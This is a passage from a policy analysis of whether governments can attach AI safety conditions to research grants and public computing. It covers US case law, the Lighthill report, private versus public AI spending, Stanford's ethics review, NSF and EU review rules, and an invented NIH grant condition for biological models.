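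The proposal is not in force. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that the proposal drew almost half a million responses and that opponents threatened to sue. A temporary spending law blocks it until December 11. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). In early December, none of the pending funding bills would have extended the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists, also asks Congress to make clear that the block covers agencies that copy parts of the proposal into their own policies.

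### Four conditions for AI research

No court seems to have ruled on a safety condition for AI research, so these cases apply only by analogy. The government would have a strong legal basis for refusing to pay for a kind of AI research, since *Rust* lets it choose what to fund. It would need to be more careful in setting conditions on how researchers behave once they have the money.

**A risk assessment before funding** is the safest of the four. Agencies already choose among proposals, and the Supreme Court has let them use fairly loose criteria. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a law directing a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" in awarding grants. An agency funding AI research could ask what a model might be able to do and who would have access to it. It should not ask applicants to declare that advanced AI threatens humanity,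 because that would resemble the pledge on prostitution.

A funding condition could also require **secure storage of model weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A rule about locks, passwords and access lists governs conduct, as the Solomon Amendment did, and Stanford accepted the parts of its contract that protected patients' personal details and proprietary information. The rule is more open to a First Amendment challenge if it also stops researchers from releasing weights that they want to share. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is weaker for weights, because people can read code but learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. A university could still make it, so an agency would be wise to keep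 its storage rule separate from any limit on release.

**Delayed publication of hazardous results** is much more exposed, because the Stanford case is so similar. Greene held that even a temporary restraint on speech needs exceptional justification. A clause that covered results which "could increase dangerous capabilities" would also be about as vague as the one he rejected. An agency could improve its chances in several ways:

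- list the kinds of result that it wants to see, such as working methods for disabling a model's safeguards;
- use expert reviewers who must give written reasons;
- set a short deadline, after which the authors may publish;
- cover only results from the funded project.

Such a clause might survive in court, but an agency could not count on that. Adleman's terms were more precise than those in the heart contract, because they had a fixed deadline and relied on the existing rules for classified information, but a judge like Greene might have rejected them too. A 1985 presidential directive also weighs against such a clause, because it directs that federally funded basic research remain unrestricted as far as possible and that the government classify results it needs to control. An agency that expects hazardous results could fund the project as classified work from the start, or invite authors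 to submit papers voluntarily, as the NSA did.

**A rule for privately funded work** at the same institution could be fairly safe in court or the most vulnerable of all, depending on what it requires. Requiring a university to secure every dangerous model on campus is much like requiring it to admit recruiters to every school, and the recombinant DNA rules have covered privately funded work in this way for decades. The agency would still need clear authority from Congress, because it would be regulating research it does not pay for. A rule that delayed publication of privately funded results would control speech outside the program, as the ban on editorials did, and a court would very probably strike it down.

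### Outside the United States

The First Amendment protects American institutions much better than it does their foreign partners. The organizations that won in 2013 went back to court for their foreign affiliates and lost in 2020. The Supreme Court held that foreign organizations do not have the same rights, as MTSU's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc. II* explains. A US agency could therefore impose a publication delay on a laboratory abroad that it could not safely impose on Stanford.

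Other governments also face legal limits. Germany's constitution explicitly protects freedom of research, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, so a German or EU court could treat a limit on publication as a restriction on science. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament could attach almost any condition to research money by statute. But judges can overturn a funding agency's decision if the agency exceeded its powers or acted irrationally.

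## How much AI research depends on public money

A condition on public funding has no effect on a laboratory that doesn't want the money, even if the condition survives in court. AI researchers in Britain once depended almost entirely on state funding, and in 1973 one critical report helped set their work back a decade. The companies that now train the most capable models rely mostly on private money.

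### Britain in 1973

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh was one of the few places doing AI research, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Donald Michie started a small group there in 1963. It became a department three years later thanks to a large grant from the Science Research Council, according to Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*. The American AI researcher John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, called the council the main funder of scientific research at British universities.

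The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent view of the field. It was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, as Lighthill (1973) noted at the start of *Artificial Intelligence*, and it knew that the senior staff at Edinburgh were quarrelling. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered him at the start. Lighthill worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40.

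Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer models that helped biologists and psychologists understand the brain. He was scathing about the work in between, which sought general principles of intelligence and often involved building robots. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Howe recalls that Lighthill's report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted ten years. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh in 1971, remembers a drastic reduction in funding. By 1979 the university's AI department had only four academic staff. Some of that decline was due to reorganization, as Michie had moved to a separate unit and two theorists had joined the computer science department.

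The researchers who remained worked mainly on automated reasoning, models of human thought and computers for teaching children. They also developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan for advanced computers. Britain responded to that project in 1983 with its own research program, and the Edinburgh department soon grew from four academics to 15.

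The best-known researchers to leave Edinburgh went to other British universities. Richard Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, before the report, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins for Sussex in 1974. Some younger researchers went to the United States. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, Americans who had done pioneering work on automated proof, went home in 1973. Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh and later helped found modern deep learning, moved to California in 1978 after struggling to find funding in Britain. Some of these researchers might have left anyway.

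Lighthill denied doing any harm. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he blamed the departures on the quarrels and wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh "to flourish". He was not a neutral judge, and two reviewers had just recommended a significant upgrading of the department's staff and facilities. But the quarrels were real, so the report was probably not the only cause of the decline.

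The council did all this without bans or conditions. Becoming less willing to fund research was enough, because British academics had few other sources of money.

### Who pays now

The US government still spends a good deal on AI research. Agencies outside the Defense Department requested roughly $3.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The accounts summarized in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply that its expenses were about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

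Part of that money pays for serving customers, so research spending is a fairer comparison. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, almost three times what the civilian agencies had requested for a full year. Other frontier developers spend on a similar scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

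Companies also make most of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 percent, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. The list is hand-picked to include models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical importance, so it leaves out most academic work. Universities still write most AI research papers. A condition on public money could therefore cover much of the published research but almost none of the leading models.

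The private sector owned 40 percent of the AI computing power in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in 2019 and 80 percent by 2025, when governments and universities together had less than 20 percent. Epoch AI calculates that public computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private computing power grew by a factor of 2.7. If those rates continued for another five years, the public share would fall to about 3 percent.

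### The National AI Research Resource

NSF leads the main American effort to give academics more computing power, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations center with a partner in Texas.

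The award comes to $7 million a year. Anthropic spent about $35 million on an average day in 2025. Its expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the whole award would cover less than five hours of the company's spending.

The comparison understates the public effort, because the award pays for operations (a national web portal, user support, training and coordination) and not for the computers. The computing power comes from companies and from machines that other public budgets pay for. NSF counts more than 25 private partners in the pilot, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. So some of the compute that looks public comes from the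 industry that a safety condition would most need to reach.

Still, 900 teams is a meaningful number of academic groups, and many of them could not easily pay for the same resources themselves. Providing those resources gives NSF leverage over them, but not over a company that can buy its own machines.

### A rough formula

A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of work that a condition covers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for AI:

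reduction = s × (1 − r) × c

Here s is the share of the restricted work that the condition covers, r is the share of that covered work that other funders or countries replace, and c is the rate of compliance. Suppose others replace 30 percent of the covered work and 90 percent of recipients comply. In a field where public money pays for 80 percent of the work, the reduction is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 50 percent. Where public money pays for 2 percent, the reduction is only about 1 percent.

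| Field and rule | s | r | c | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% publicly funded, project-level condition | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 2% publicly funded, project-level condition | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.3% |
| 2% publicly funded, institution-wide condition, recipients do 10% of the work | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 6.3% |

In the last row, public money still pays for only 2 percent of the work, but an institution-wide rule covers all of the 10 percent done by universities that receive public money. Such a rule should also lower r, because a laboratory can't avoid it by paying for the experiment with a donor's money.

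An institution-wide rule would also cover any frontier developer that accepted a small federal grant. If that developer did a fifth of all frontier work, s would rise by 20 percentage points. But a company with billions in revenue would return the grant to avoid the rule.

An r of 30 percent is probably too low in the second case, because a field with so little public money usually has plenty of private money. If private money replaced 80 percent of the restricted work, the reduction would be less than half a percent. Donors and states took years to replace federal funding for stem cell research, but AI companies already have the money and staff.

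The formula also leaves out any chilling effect and treats all work as equally dangerous. A condition might cover 2 percent of AI spending but half the experiments in one hazardous specialty, so a funder should estimate s for the hazard it is worried about rather than for AI as a whole.

### Where the public share is high

Many university computer science groups depend on grants for students' salaries and on shared machines for computing. But public support has become less reliable. Since April 2025, NSF has terminated grants en masse, including some for projects on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. A professor who has lost a grant for political reasons may look for company money, and conditions attached to public project grants would then no longer apply to the work.

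AI models for biology may be the most promising target for funding conditions. Many are small enough for a university group to train, and much of their training data comes from publicly funded databases, such as the Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures. Even here, s is well below 100 percent. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein structures. The Arc Institute, a private nonprofit, led the development of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. But the institute worked with scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, so an institution-wide condition could have covered their part of the project.

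The federal government pays for nearly all the work at the national laboratories and owns most of the sites. It hardly needs funding conditions there, because it can give instructions through the laboratories' operating contracts. It may also want some of these laboratories to study dangerous capabilities for national defense.

Conditions on public funding can also reach start-ups that train models on public computers. A start-up that can't afford to rent thousands of chips has a strong reason to accept whatever terms come with access. Public funders lose this leverage once investors give the company enough money to rent computers elsewhere, which often happens before it has built anything very capable.

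### People and methods

The government's share of spending may understate its influence, because public money trains the people and produces many of the methods that companies later use. Edinburgh is an example. Williams and colleagues describe an early neural network that researchers there published in 1969, and Michie's machine, originally built from matchboxes, that learned to play noughts and crosses from its wins and losses. Companies now use far more powerful versions of both ideas. Hinton wrote his thesis at Edinburgh when funding was scarce after the Lighthill report, and Google hired him in 2013.

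This is a strong argument for funding universities, but funders gain little control over what companies eventually build. A grant condition stops applying to students when they leave, and nobody reading Hinton's 1977 thesis on computer vision could have known where neural networks would lead.

The flow of knowledge between universities and companies has also become more one-sided. Stanford HAI found that developers had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so academics often cannot study how the leading systems were made. Companies may also eventually need fewer new researchers. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

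Safety habits may carry over from academia to industry better than restrictions do. Biotechnology companies in the 1970s drew on academics who already worked under the NIH Guidelines, which probably helped spread the safety rules. AI students who learned to protect dangerous models and test them carefully might likewise keep those habits in industry, though an employer in a hurry could easily override them.

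### What else binds frontier developers

If funding conditions can't reach the largest companies, other rules would have to cover them. The United States has few federal rules specifically for frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

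All of this is voluntary, and the order says its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also gives universities no new duties, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

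Under a less noticed clause, the White House budget office must look for existing grant money that could go to applicants developing advanced AI for finding software vulnerabilities. The government is using public money here to encourage a capability that a safety condition might restrict, because attackers could use it too.

Although the system is voluntary, federal and state governments can still impose requirements on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

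The federal government could also attach conditions to its purchases, since a company that takes no grants may still want government customers. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Such conditions could improve the products the government buys, but they would have less influence on a developer's other research. Anthropic, for example, had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter and could afford to turn down a contract with terms it disliked.

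### Foreign substitutes

British researchers who lost their funding in the 1970s could turn to richer laboratories in the United States. Today, no foreign government could replace the resources of an American frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan play only marginal roles. Germany's JUPITER, a public machine that was the most powerful in Europe when it opened in 2025, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, which are chips of a similar generation.

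A small part of JUPITER, however, would be enough for a university group. Access to European public machines generally requires a link to an eligible institution, but a foreign co-author can often provide one. American stem cell scientists found partners this way. China produced 30 of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, but export controls and security rules may make it a less practical destination for many Americans.

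Researchers may not need another government's help, because they can rent computing power from a commercial cloud company and download the models that many developers make public. A scientist can therefore study or modify an existing model almost anywhere, for a small fraction of what it cost to train. So the academic work that a US funding condition could reach most easily is also the easiest to move elsewhere.

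If the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan attached the same safety conditions to their publicly funded computers, an academic who disliked the rules in one place would gain little by applying to another. Anyone who could pay could still use commercial clouds.

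## Safety conditions on AI grants

Grant conditions can reach university researchers most easily, but US agencies have asked little of them when their projects involve AI. Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 grant notices that federal agencies outside defense and intelligence published between 2009 and 2024. They found 407 that funded AI work or encouraged grantees to use AI, and only nine that set AI-specific criteria or restrictions.

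### What the grant notices require

Bateyko and Levy started with 80,246 records on Grants.gov, the government's central website for grants. They kept the competitive programs whose full notices they could obtain and searched the text for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". They read the 633 matching notices by hand and discarded 226 in which the term was irrelevant. Only 68 of the remaining 407 mentioned AI in their short public summaries, so searching the summaries alone would have missed most of them.

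The agencies mostly promoted AI. In 109 notices they suggested it as a tool for other goals, such as finding tenants at risk of eviction. Another 25 notices dealt with areas such as policing, education and health care, where an agency that used AI for its own decisions would probably first have to test it and assess its effects.

The nine notices with guardrails had little in common. The Energy Department asked applicants to describe their AI methods and say who would be responsible for them. The National Institute of Justice wanted grantees to hand over prototypes of anti-trafficking tools for outside auditing. The Library of Congress barred grantees from making teaching materials with generative AI, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a water pollution program. The State Department excluded AI projects from one program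 partly because it had no expert to evaluate them. None of the guardrails Bateyko and Levy describe concerns whether a model could gain dangerous abilities.

The count omits NSF and NIH, which fund much of the country's basic research. They are probably missing because they publish notices on their own sites. Many other agencies post only a link on Grants.gov. Nine is therefore a minimum, though it would take a great many missing conditions to change the overall conclusion.

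The White House could have set one rule for all agencies' AI grants but twice left grants out. After President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to manage the risks of AI but exempted their grants from the mandatory practices. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants, so Bateyko and Levy think the omission was deliberate. OMB may simply have left them out because its memo was about agencies' own use of AI. The Trump administration replaced the memo in 2025 and again left grants out. Agencies could apply the practices to grants voluntarily, but of the 22 agency plans that Bateyko and Levy checked, only two mentioned grants, both in passing.

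### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The main trial of a stronger requirement is at a Stanford University institute, where since 2020 researchers who win AI grants have had to address their project's risks to society before they receive the money. These are the university's own grants, so the trial tests a method of review and not a government's power to impose one.

The designers chose funding because they had few other ways to reach everybody. American universities already have review boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but federal rules tell those boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains a model on existing data may never come before them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how the new review works:

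1. With the grant proposal, researchers submit a statement, often about a page long, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also explain how they will reduce those risks in the design of the project.
2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and forwards the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each one, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel discusses the most worrying cases.
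4. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks other teams to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the small projects' lead researchers and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58 percent said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though nearly a third would do so only if they had to. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something they had changed. One engineer, whose project concerned well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question.

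These results show that researchers will tolerate such a review, but are weak evidence that it makes research safer. The researchers described their own behavior to the people who ran the program, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and there was no comparison group. A few had applied because the grants came with a review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. Stanford had also chosen to adopt the review, whereas a federal agency would have to impose it on universities.

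The process could be lenient, as it was for a project on satellite images. The researchers admitted that authoritarian governments might use their models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to build their own. The panelists replied that this was an assumption and that naming a danger did nothing to prevent it, but they cleared the project without requiring the researchers to respond.

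By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to NSF. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80 percent of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61 percent. Catastrophic risk was not among the common categories, although some kinds of misuse could be catastrophic.

In one case, a team wanted to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. After reading the examples in the statement form, the researchers realized that a poisoner could use the same tool to find toxic chemicals. They offered to publicize the intended uses and monitor users, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began to develop a framework for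 misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review had found a serious hazard early, but nobody yet knew what safeguards to require.

### Section 10343

Congress has already told NSF to do something similar. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, gave NSF's director until August 9, 2024, to require that proposals include "ethical and societal considerations" where these apply. The director must evaluate those considerations when reviewing proposals.

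The section would cover safety as well as ethics. Applicants may describe foreseeable ways their research could lead to significant harm, intended or not, and explain how they would reduce it. NSF must write guidance on what counts as foreseeable, fund research on the subject and encourage grantees to update their answers every year.

But the duty is weak, because an applicant may simply assert that no risks are apparent, and the answers affect funding only "as deemed necessary by the Director". A researcher who has thought hard about misuse could submit a more alarming proposal than one who just asserted that there were no apparent risks. NSF could reduce that problem by having reviewers check the assertion, as the Stanford panel did when it raised new issues on 26 of 35 small projects.

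NSF has been slow to carry out the instruction. It published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) 18 days after the deadline for the finished rule. NSF asked the public which research might cause harm and how reviewers should weigh it, and accepted responses until December 13. Stanford HAI suggested using the section of every NSF proposal that already describes the project's benefits to society, and adding a reviewer with relevant expertise where needed. Seger (2024), in *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*, reports that a federation of biology societies pointed NSF to practices NIH already uses.

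NSF does not seem to have introduced the statement on societal risk that Congress ordered. It put off its 2026 proposal guide and issued a supplement to the old one. The supplement's listed revisions include drones and foreign gifts to universities, but not the statement. In June 2026 NSF released a draft that would replace the guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the main changes, and the statement is not among them. The draft does adopt the new federal term for dangerous pathogen research. The University of California (2026) urged NSF not to issue the draft in that form, partly because it relied on the White House's unfinished rule on grants.

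NSF has done more to fund research on these questions than to make applicants answer them. NSF and private partners gave more than $18 million to 44 teams working on the responsible design of new technologies. In April 2025, NSF offered another $12 million, with AI as one of three topics, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025). These grants may produce useful methods, but they go to people who already want to work on the problem.

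Even a completed rule could become a formality. NSF has asked applicants about the "broader impacts" of their work since 1997. In *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, David Guston, who ran a center on the social effects of nanotechnology, recalls the philosopher Adam Briggle's criticism that the criterion treated every impact as a benefit and left science unchanged. Under Section 10343, NSF would at least ask applicants about harm.

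### Ethics review in the European Union

Under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program for 2021 to 2027, applicants complete an ethics self-assessment with their proposals. The European Commission screens proposals for ethical problems with the help of outside experts and sends serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment. It can write requirements into the grant agreement, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, and check during the project whether the grantee has met them. By law it must reject or end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable.

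In the form's AI section, applicants must say whether their system could discriminate against people, influence human decisions, harm society or the environment, or form part of a weapon. Guidance from the Commission explains how to build ethical requirements into a system from the start. A separate security questionnaire covers possible misuse of the results.

Like Stanford's review, this is a condition of funding, but a public funder imposes it, and it binds companies as well as universities if they accept a grant. It also depends less on goodwill, because the requirements become part of a contract. But it covers only the funded project, and its questions about AI mainly concern rights, fairness and human control. An applicant could answer all of them carefully without testing whether a model helps people break into computer networks.

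The review's effect on AI projects appears to be largely unmeasured. Its records can show how often experts added requirements, but not what the researchers would have done without them. The Commission could measure this effect by randomly assigning borderline projects to a light or full review and having independent experts compare the finished systems.

### The gap for biological models

AI models for biology are the best test of whether a government can set better safety conditions on AI grants, because university groups build many of them with public money and their hazards are more specific than those of AI in general. For example, a model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus can help scientists update a vaccine, or help someone make a virus that evades it.

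The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on pathogens does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved, so it mostly does not restrict such models. A team could therefore use a federal grant to design a virus even if the policy barred it from using that grant to build the virus.

The White House's science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but the policy does not restrict that work. The policy sets no date for the group to report and gives it no power over grants. It is unclear whether the group has met. NIH's planned biosafety rules would not restrict such work either, since the draft covers research "in laboratory settings".

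The policy does not explain the exemption. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI, so officials may not have wanted to slow it down. But the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people make pathogens.

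The best argument for closing the gap is that a published model is very hard to withdraw. A laboratory can destroy a virus, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can share them indefinitely. The later checks are also incomplete, because the ban on building dangerous agents applies to federally funded work and the new screening of DNA orders covers federal grantees. Someone with private money could download a taxpayer-funded model and avoid both.

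In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. They cannot infect people, and a virus that could would be much harder to design, but the method is broadly the same.

Opponents can reply that a virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it and gets it to work, which takes materials and skill. Laboratories and DNA suppliers are therefore natural places for a check, which would work whichever model produced the design. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Such a law would cover privately funded buyers, which a condition on an AI grant could not.

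A condition would also apply to much harmless work. The same kinds of model help design drugs and enzymes, and few people can predict what a new model will be able to do. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes that uncertainty as the main obstacle to guardrails. A vague rule could repeat the 2025 suspensions, which affected research on tuberculosis and protective antibodies. Hazardous projects could also move to companies or foreign laboratories, where American officials would know less about them.

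I think these objections defeat a prohibition but not a narrow condition. A condition on the few projects that train models on data about dangerous viruses would leave most of computational biology unaffected. Mandatory DNA screening would probably do more good than any rule on grants, but Congress should not delay either one for the other. A determined person may still find a supplier that does not screen, so an earlier check also makes sense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA orders as separate points for prevention.

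### A condition for one grant

Suppose a university group asks NIH for $2 million to train a model on the genomes of flu viruses and coronaviruses. The group wants to predict which mutations will let a virus escape existing vaccines, so that manufacturers can update the vaccines sooner. The following terms are an invented example of what NIH could require.

| Step | What the grant would require |
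|---|---|
| Trigger | The terms apply if a project trains a model, or trains an existing one further, on the genomes of viruses that infect people or on data about how mutations change those viruses |
| Assessment | Two outside experts review a short statement of possible misuse before the award, and review the model again before anyone outside the team can use it |
| Safeguard | The group keeps the weights on a secure server with a record of every user, and outside scientists apply for access |
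| Check | An independent team runs agreed tests on the finished model and sends the results directly to NIH |
| Sanction | NIH holds back $400,000 until it has the results and can bar anyone who deliberately misled it from new grants |

The trigger depends on data because computing power would be a poor guide. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. But someone can further train a large public model on a few viruses with a tiny fraction of that computation. The team behind the DNA model Evo 2, led by the Arc Institute, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability through further training.

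A data trigger has its own loophole, because the group could use the grant to build a general model of harmless genomes and add the genomes of the dangerous viruses afterward with a donor's money. To prevent that, NIH would have to extend the condition to later versions of the model made anywhere at the university. The condition would then be partly institution-wide, and NIH would need clearer legal authority to impose it. Section 10343 might support a risk statement at NSF, but it does not mention privately funded work and does not apply to NIH.

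The assessment is likely to understate the risks, because applicants want the grant and know more about the model than the reviewers do. Early applicants at Stanford named risks but argued that these were unlikely, until the organizers required a plan for reducing them. Reviewers should also ask what the new model would add to tools that anyone can already download. Applicants should have to show this comparison, because otherwise they can easily use the existing tools as an excuse, as in the satellite project. The terms require a second review after training because even honest experts will sometimes misjudge a model that does not exist yet.

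There may be too few experts to review these grants well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* warns that grant reviewers often lack AI expertise, and suggests that agencies share specialists. Here the reviewers would also need to understand virology. A shared panel could handle the few cases that a narrow trigger would send it, but a broad trigger would soon create a backlog, leaving researchers to wait months for routine approvals.

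Secure storage is the simplest requirement to write and perhaps the easiest to break, because one student with a copy of the weights can defeat it. It also requires a server and staff to judge access requests, which nobody is paying for after the grant ends. NIH should include several years of those costs in the award and say who takes over the model if the group disbands.

Open-science rules could conflict with these conditions. NSF's draft guide would require researchers to deposit the data behind a paper as soon as the paper is published. If that data included measurements of how mutations help a virus escape immunity, anyone could train a similar model without using the secure server. The grant terms would have to state which rule takes priority, though a court might not accept a limit on publishing the data.

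Testing the finished model is difficult because the most direct way to find out whether a predicted mutation defeats a vaccine is to make a virus with that mutation, which the July 2026 policy may forbid. Testers could instead hide some known variants from the model during training and see whether it predicts their effects. This is much safer, but a model might do well on past variants and badly on new ones, or the reverse. Testers would also miss any abilities they didn't look for. Sending the results directly to NIH would at least avoid the weakness in the EcoHealth case, where the funder had to ask the grantee for data the grantee did not have.

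NIH should check every model that meets the trigger, because random audits might not deter anyone. For example, a research group might be able to save $150,000 by ignoring the storage rules. If NIH checked a quarter of grants and withheld $400,000 from groups that broke the rules, the expected loss would be $100,000, which is less than the group would save. If NIH checked all of them, the expected loss would be the full $400,000. Few grants would meet a narrow trigger, so checking them all should be affordable.

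The agency would also have to be willing to withhold the money. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies recover funds over procedural failings but almost never withhold them when a grantee breaks the substantive requirements of a program. An official who has supported a project for three years may not want to declare it a failure over a missing test. A fixed payment that NIH releases only when the test results arrive makes withholding easier, because the official only has to wait rather than start a punishment. It also gives the group a reason to finish the tests before releasing the model, which matters because NIH cannot recover weights that are already online, even if it keeps the $400,000.

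## Safety conditions on public computing power

A public computing center can act on a breach sooner than a grant agency that pays in yearly installments, which may discover the breach only after it has paid for most of the work. The center allocates computer time to a stated project, its software counts every hour the project uses, and its staff can stop a program while it is running. The center also keeps the usage records itself, whereas NIH had to ask EcoHealth for notebooks that were in Wuhan.

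Computing time is harder to divert than cash because nobody can pay a salary with it. But a group that runs its approved project on a free public machine could spend the savings on renting chips for an unapproved one. The computing center also loses control of a model once someone has copied it to another computer.

### From application to release

Suppose a British university group wants to train a model that finds and repairs faults in scientific software. The same skill could help an attacker find security holes. The group applies for 720,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. (A GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models, and one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.)

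Under UKRI's *AI open access call*, which Britain's main public research funder ran in 2026, a group applied by describing its project, the computing it needed and everyone who would use the machine. Other applicants then reviewed the proposal. Each applicant had to assess up to five proposals or have its own rejected, and officials could use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. One of the four criteria was how the group would handle ethical or responsible research. Reviewers at this stage could see only what the group intended, so they had to guess what its model would be able to do. Those who had applied for time to study fusion or new materials may have known little about computer security.

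If the group succeeds, it gets a fixed allocation and a quota that spreads its use over the project. Each member gets a separate user account for that project. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* treats any activity outside the project as misuse, and the group may send and receive data only from locations that the university or UKRI has approved.

Scheduling software on a large shared machine normally gives the center a record of who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. But these records would look much the same whether a group was training a model to repair faults or to exploit them. To tell the difference, somebody would have to examine the training data or test the model. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* let the university ask for information about users' software, data and results to check that users are following the rules.

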